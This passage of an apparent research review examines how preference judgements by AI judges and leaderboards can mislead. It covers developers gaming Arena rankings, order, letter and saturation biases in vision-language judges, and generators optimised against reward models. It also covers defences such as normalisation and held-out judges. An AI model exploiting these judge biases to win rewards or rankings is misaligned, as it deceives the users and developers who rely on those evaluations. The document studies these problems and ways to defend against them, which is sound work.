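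Singh and colleagues offer some evidence of this from chatbots. They trained three versions of a language model, with Arena conversations making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data, and compared each with a version of Llama 3.1. As the share of Arena data increased, the win rate on a set of difficult Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not improve (66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%). However, Arena objected that an AI model judged the contests, so the result may not apply to human voters. MMLU is also a weak test of whether the gains carry over to other tasks, because practice at conversation is unlikely to teach a model many new facts.

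Unequal access to voter data strengthens the argument that developers can game the rankings. When Arena tests an unreleased model, it shares conversation data with the developer, so a company that tests many variants can learn more about the voters than one that tests a single model. Singh and colleagues also found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word the following month, so recent data can include some of the prompts in the next test. Two equally capable developers could therefore rank far apart.

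Publishing the luckiest of several scores and entering a version that users can't get are both gaming on either view, because neither gives anyone a better image. Training on votes is harder to classify, because it can make a generator better for most people and also fit it too closely to Arena. The version of FLUX.2-dev that Ban and colleagues retrained, for example, had a smaller advantage on prompts from outside Arena. Arena could measure how much of a generator's gain carries over by withholding some prompts and votes from every developer, including its own researchers, and publishing a separate rating based on them.

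## What a preference judgement is evidence of

A developer who trains on votes and a traveller who lets an agent pick a hotel both treat a choice between pictures as evidence that one option is better. If a judge picks the hotel photo with warmer light, that conclusion follows only if four premises hold:

1. The judge would give the same answer a second time.
2. The answer depends on the pictures, not on their order, position or label.
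3. The features that decide the answer are ones the traveller or developer cares about.
4. All of this stays true once someone has selected the pictures because they win.

### Consistent answers can be wrong

In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, Huang, Song and Chen (2026) gave five VLM judges pairs of edited images, each pair made from the same photo and instruction, and asked which edit was better. When asked the same question again, the judges changed between 1.0% and 10.5% of their verdicts. The judges were fairly consistent, but the researchers had reduced their randomness where they could, so a judge on its ordinary settings may vary more.

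Taking the majority of several answers would remove much of the remaining noise, but it can't correct a bias. If a judge picks the more saturated of two photos 80% of the time, whatever they show, the majority of five independent answers will be for the more saturated photo 94% of the time.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measure two properties separately. Invariance is the share of cases in which a verdict stays the same after a change that shouldn't affect it. Sensitivity is the share in which the verdict changes after a change that should affect it. They prove that any value of one can occur with any value of the other. For example, a judge that calls every hotel room excellent has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0. We therefore can't infer whether a judge notices relevant changes from the fact that it ignores irrelevant ones.

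In one test, seven language models judged whether scientific claims went further than their evidence, and human annotators decided which rewordings of the claims changed the correct verdict. The models kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the rewordings that made no difference, but changed them after only 31.9% of the rewordings that did. These models read only text, so image judges may do better or worse. A similar test for hotel photos could move a photo from the left side of the comparison to the right, and then edit out the room's window. If the judge's score stays the same after both changes, it doesn't help a traveller who wants daylight.

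A judge's agreement with human labels does not prove that its judgments are valid. In five public collections of text judgments, Chen and colleagues could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels from the surface form of the answers alone. A judge could therefore score well on such a collection without understanding what the answers meant.

### When the order decides

Huang and colleagues' judges were much less consistent when the researchers swapped the order of the two images. The most affected model, Qwen3.5, reversed 60.9% of its verdicts after the swap, compared with 10.5% when it answered the same question twice. A judge can therefore be fairly consistent across repeated runs even when its answer depends mainly on which image comes first.

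Cherep and colleagues, like many other researchers, discarded the pairs on which a model's answer changed with the order. Huang and colleagues point out that this filters the problem without resolving it. For Qwen3.5, it would discard most of the data. It also probably leaves mainly the easy comparisons, since *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) reports that, when models judged texts, order effects occurred mostly on pairs that people had rated close together. But every model was also somewhat inconsistent on pairs that people had rated far apart, so a changed answer doesn't prove that two options are about equally good.

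A judge used in training also needs to be tested with every pair of images in both orders. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) tests its image judges this way, and warns that an order-biased judge gives a generator a spurious reward. If a test always showed the preferred image first, a judge that always picked the first image would score 100%, and reversing every pair would reduce its score to zero.

The text accompanying the images can also affect which one a judge prefers. When Huang and colleagues falsely told the judges that most evaluators preferred one of the two edits, every judge chose that edit more often.

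### Twelve products on a shelf

On a page with many options, swapping two pictures isn't enough to explain a model's choice. If the model picks the top-left product, marked A, it may be responding to the product, its position at the top of the image or the letter A. Kim and colleagues built a set of test images, ShelfSight, to separate these explanations.

Each image shows 12 products from one category, such as soft drinks, on four shelves with three positions each. Across twelve arrangements, each product appears in every position exactly once. The products are labelled A to L, in reading order in some images, in reverse order in others and at random in the rest. The model is asked for the letter of the product it would put in its basket.

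The researchers fitted a conditional logit in which an option's utility is the sum of three effects:

U = α + γ + δ

Here α depends on the letter, γ on the position and δ on the product. The design can separate these effects. If the letter A keeps winning regardless of its product or position, the fit attributes those wins to α.

| Chooser | Letter A multiplies the odds by | Top shelf instead of bottom multiplies the odds by | Picks the product that meets a stated need |
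|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 2.3 | 1.9 | 96% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 95% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 8.8 | 2.0 | 90% |
| People | Not tested | 1.1 | Not tested |

The figure for letter A is relative to an average letter. If all 12 products were equally good, GPT-6 Luna would choose the one marked A nearly half the time, instead of one time in 12. The effect comes mostly from the letter A itself, because the first label had a much smaller advantage when the labels ran from M to X.

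The models' preference for the top shelf is also several times stronger than people's. For Qwen3.8-Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, it is a preference for the top of the image. When the researchers turned the picture upside down, these models favoured the physical bottom shelf, which now appeared at the top. The models could read labels on the bottom shelf about as well as on the top one, so difficulty reading the lower labels doesn't explain the preference.

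The last column of the table shows how much a clear question helps. Kim and colleagues replaced a general request, such as one for a first-aid item, with a specific one that only one product met, such as "something to check whether you have a fever". The models then nearly always chose the right product, regardless of its position. Letters and positions have the most influence when the question leaves the choice open, as in "which hotel would you recommend?"

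### Subtracting the letter A

Once the researchers know how letters and positions affect a model's answers, they can subtract those effects from its answers about new shelves. They tested this on 62 real shelf photos, each with 6 to 12 labelled products. To measure the effects without influence from the products, they made copies of the photos with the labelled products painted over in grey.

On these grey copies, Qwen3.8-Flash chose the first letter 45.3% of the time, although no products were visible. An even choice would have given 9.0%. Subtracting the effects estimated from other grey copies reduced the first letter's share to 13.9%. On the photos with the products visible, the same correction reduced it from 37.3% to 10.0%.

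The correction takes little extra work and removes most of the letter bias, but the corrected answers are still an imperfect guide to what a model prefers. On the ShelfSight images, the researchers compared each model's ranking of products with a reference ranking based on its answers to many other images of the same category. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings matched. The correction raised the correlation from 0.44 to 0.54 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and from 0.44 to 0.52 for GPT-6 Luna, but it stayed at 0.56 for Qwen3.8-Flash.

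The effects also have to be measured separately for each type of image. GPT-6 Luna favoured the top of the ShelfSight images but the bottom of real photos, so a correction estimated on one would worsen its answers on the other. A booking site would need to calibrate on its own pages, and probably recalibrate whenever the model changed.

### What simulated shoppers get right

Market researchers already use AI models as synthetic consumers, in place of people in surveys and product tests. Despite the bias towards the letter A, Kim and colleagues conclude that VLMs are good synthetic shoppers. They gave the models descriptions or purchase records of real customers and had the models shop in a simulated store. Several patterns in the results matched real purchases well.

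| Pattern | Real shoppers | VLM shoppers |
|---|---|---|
| Items per trip in Taiwan, customers living far from the store relative to those nearby | 1.33 | 1.30 |
| Store-brand share in the US, low-income relative to high-income households | 1.16 | 1.10 to 1.12 |
| Purchases of a product with a promotional display, relative to one without | 1.37 to 1.54 | 1.40 |
| Percentage change in purchases when a product's price rises by 1% | −0.70 to −2.62 | −1.09 |

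The Taiwanese result is particularly impressive because the models received only each customer's age and area of residence. In Russia, they received only age and gender, and still reproduced much of the difference between groups in how often people bought alcohol (a correlation of 0.56). For American households, they reproduced the differences between demographic groups about twice as well as a regression trained on 383 households.

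The models' predictions of which Russian groups buy more of the store's own brand were nearly the reverse of the truth, with a correlation of −0.81. The models also did badly at predicting which groups made larger trips. When they had a household's own records, their baskets matched its later trips slightly less well than baskets from a simple program that sampled from the household's past purchase rates (0.291 against 0.307).

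These results mostly describe averages over many shoppers and trips, where errors in individual choices can cancel out. The simulated store also listed products in a new random order each time, so that no one product would benefit from its position. A retailer could reasonably use such a simulation for a first estimate of how a group will respond to a promotion. Deciding which of two pictures shoppers prefer is a different task, and general-purpose models did no better than chance at it in the JD.com study.

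### Features that decide the answer

Even a judge that responds to the picture itself may respond to an irrelevant feature. In a further test, when Kim and colleagues drew a yellow frame around one product, its share of choices rose to between 4.4 and 5.8 times its previous level in the three models, although the product had not improved. Reward models' preference for attractive faces is a similar problem.

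Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Read-out*, looked inside five small and medium-sized VLMs to find out why their judgments of photo quality differ from people's. They showed each model photographs that people had rated and measured how strongly it favoured the word "good" over "poor". Relative to human opinion, all five models gave too much weight to colourfulness and too little to sharpness. In the main collection of photographs, colourfulness had almost no relation to people's ratings, while sharpness had a fairly strong one.

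The models had the information they needed to match people's ratings. When the researchers fitted a simple formula to signals in the part of the model that processes images, the formula's scores correlated at 0.90 or more with people's ratings, while the models' own answers reached only 0.54 to 0.80. Much of the loss came at the last step, where the model turns its internal state into words. Rewriting a single unit in the last layer raised the smallest model's correlation from 0.64 to 0.80. But the repair did not carry over to yes-or-no questions, so a judge's reliability can depend on the question's wording.

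The prompt can also change which features affect a model's choice. The models in Kim and colleagues' study could read nearly every price tag, but price had little effect on their choices until the prompt described a shopper on a tight budget. Two of the three models then responded to price about as strongly as real buyers do. A choice made without that instruction would be weak evidence of what a traveller with limited money should book.

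### When winners train the next judge

A judge can meet the first three conditions on ordinary photos and still fail on optimised ones. The reward model HPS predicted people's choices well in ordinary comparisons but was little better than chance at spotting the artefacts that training against it produces. Selection may also affect judges that don't exist yet, through a feedback cycle:

1. A developer trains a generator to make images that a judge prefers.
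2. Those images enter new comparisons.
3. The new comparisons train the next judge.
4. The next judge trains the next generator.

Each step happens in practice. *Wan-Image* (2026) describes an image generator whose developers refined it with preference data and reward models, so its ordinary outputs are already optimised. These outputs enter new comparisons whenever the generator competes on a leaderboard, and Ban and colleagues trained their reward model on votes from the Arena leaderboard. For language models, *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes updating the reward model with new human feedback on the improved model's answers as an established option.

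The cycle can correct mistakes. If a generator learns to make bedspreads glow because its judge likes saturation, and people then vote against those pictures, the next judge can learn to penalise them. But people can only vote on the differences they see. Suppose an image's utility is its other merits plus w times its saturation, s. When image a meets image b, saturation contributes

w × (sa − sb)

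to the gap between them. If every generator has adopted the same strong colours, sa equals sb and the contribution is zero, whatever w is. The votes then contain no information about whether people like the colours, and the next judge has no reason to abandon the old preference. Keeping some unoptimised photos in the comparisons would avoid this.

The cycle is riskier if a model supplies the votes. *SAIL* (2026) describes a method that starts with a small set of human preferences, then repeatedly trains a generator on its own images, ranked by its own estimate of what people like. This saves a lot of human effort, but later rounds include no new human votes to correct any errors in the estimate.

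The closest theoretical work concerns generators instead of judges. Earlier research found that a model trained on its own outputs comes to please people more when they select the outputs it learns from. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) covers two models that also train on each other's outputs. The researchers prove that more human selection can then help less, or even make a model worse at satisfying its users, because each model's users may want different things and each model's changes affect the other. More selection did not always help in their experiments either.

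Optimised images could plausibly make a later image judge worse, and all the parts of that cycle exist. But no published study seems to have followed a full cycle and measured whether the judge got worse.

### Evening out the styling

Cherep and colleagues tested a defence they call image normalisation. Before the judge sees two pictures, an image editor evens out visual properties that shouldn't matter to the task, such as lighting. The editor can repeat this several times, because the optimised image may have been changed over many rounds.

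Forty people each made 40 choices between originals and optimised images after three passes of normalisation. The table compares their choices with those of earlier participants, who saw the images without normalisation. The lead is the optimised image's share of choices minus the original's.

| Task | Lead without normalisation | Lead after three passes |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 44 points | 14 points |
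| Houses | 52 points | 14 points |
| Job candidates | 65 points | 16 points |
| Products | 32 points | 0 points |

Normalisation also narrowed the gap for VLMs, and three passes worked better than one, but it did not remove their preference completely.

It also made the models' answers depend more often on the order of the images. Some of this is expected if it worked, since a judge has fewer differences to choose by when two pictures look alike. But an agent that sees each pair only once will still pick one, and it may choose by position if it no longer chooses by styling.

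Normalisation also harms the seller who edited nothing. The researchers measured how similar the images were before and after treatment, and found that normalisation moved the optimised images back towards their originals but gave the unedited images some of their optimised rivals' styling. A traveller could end up choosing between two pictures that both misrepresent the rooms. Saving the unaltered photos and showing them after the choice would at least let the traveller check for differences.

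The larger uncertainty is whether normalisation keeps the differences that should affect the choice. Painting both photos grey would also reduce the lead to zero. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the experiment measured invariance to styling but not sensitivity to the quality of the room. If one hotel has more daylight, evening out the lighting could remove that advantage. A better test would include pairs where one room is known to be better and check how often the judge still picks it after normalisation.

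### Judges from outside the loop

A held-out judge can reveal whether an image has been fitted to one model's quirks. Cherep and colleagues' optimised images passed this check with all eight held-out models. However, the check can miss any mistakes that the models share.

Suppose a VLM's score for an image is the sum of the image's quality, an error that all VLMs share and an error peculiar to that VLM. The three parts are independent, each with variance 1. One judge's favourite of 100 images scores about 4.3, and each part accounts for a third of that. A held-out judge doesn't share the first judge's peculiar error, so it gives the image about 2.9 on average. People, who share neither error, would give it 1.4. Averaging the scores of a hundred held-out VLMs would still give 2.9.

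The comparison between the CVPO and VisualTextGrad editing loops seems to be a real example. All eight held-out models preferred CVPO's images, but people barely shared that preference, if at all. Someone who had consulted only the models would have seen eight apparently separate confirmations of it.

A fresh human panel is therefore a better check on whether people will like an image. But the panel's preference doesn't guarantee that the hotel is good, because people also chose the optimised photos far more often than the originals. Panels are slow, so a booking site could use one to audit its agent but not to approve every listing.

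### Narrower questions and the unedited photo

Huang and colleagues' study also offers some evidence on two other defences. In one part, the judges saw the unedited source image and gave an edit separate scores from 1 to 10 for following the instruction, editing quality and preserving other details. The researchers then made changes that should not affect how good the edit was, such as boosting the colours or adding a small sticker.

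Boosting the colours never moved the scores clearly beyond the judges' ordinary variation, whereas Li and colleagues found a bias towards colourful photos when they asked only whether a photo was good. Narrower questions and a source image for comparison may have reduced this bias, but the two studies used different models, and the colour boost may have been too small to affect the scores.

The sticker had a larger effect, although it covered at most 4% of the picture. A judge could reasonably deduct points for it when scoring how well the edit preserved details, since nobody had asked for a sticker. But it also changed the scores for following the instruction, even though a sticker in the corner has no bearing on whether the editor turned a red car blue. Those scores changed by about one point on average for Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, while they normally varied by less than 0.3 points.

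The evidence on human raters is more limited. In Mannering and colleagues' experiment, asking people about fidelity instead of taste weakened the effect of attractive faces but did not remove it. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that narrow questions work best when they have an answer that someone can check. Warm light should have less influence on answers to "Which room has a desk by a window?" than on answers to "Which room is better?", although an editor can also add a desk to the image.

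Comparing the edited photo with the original would expose the added desk. Cherep and colleagues tested only normalisation, so we don't know how much an agent would discount an edited room if it could see both versions. The sticker experiment suggests that the agent might need explicit instructions to ignore anything that appears only in the edited photo, and that we might need to test whether it follows them.
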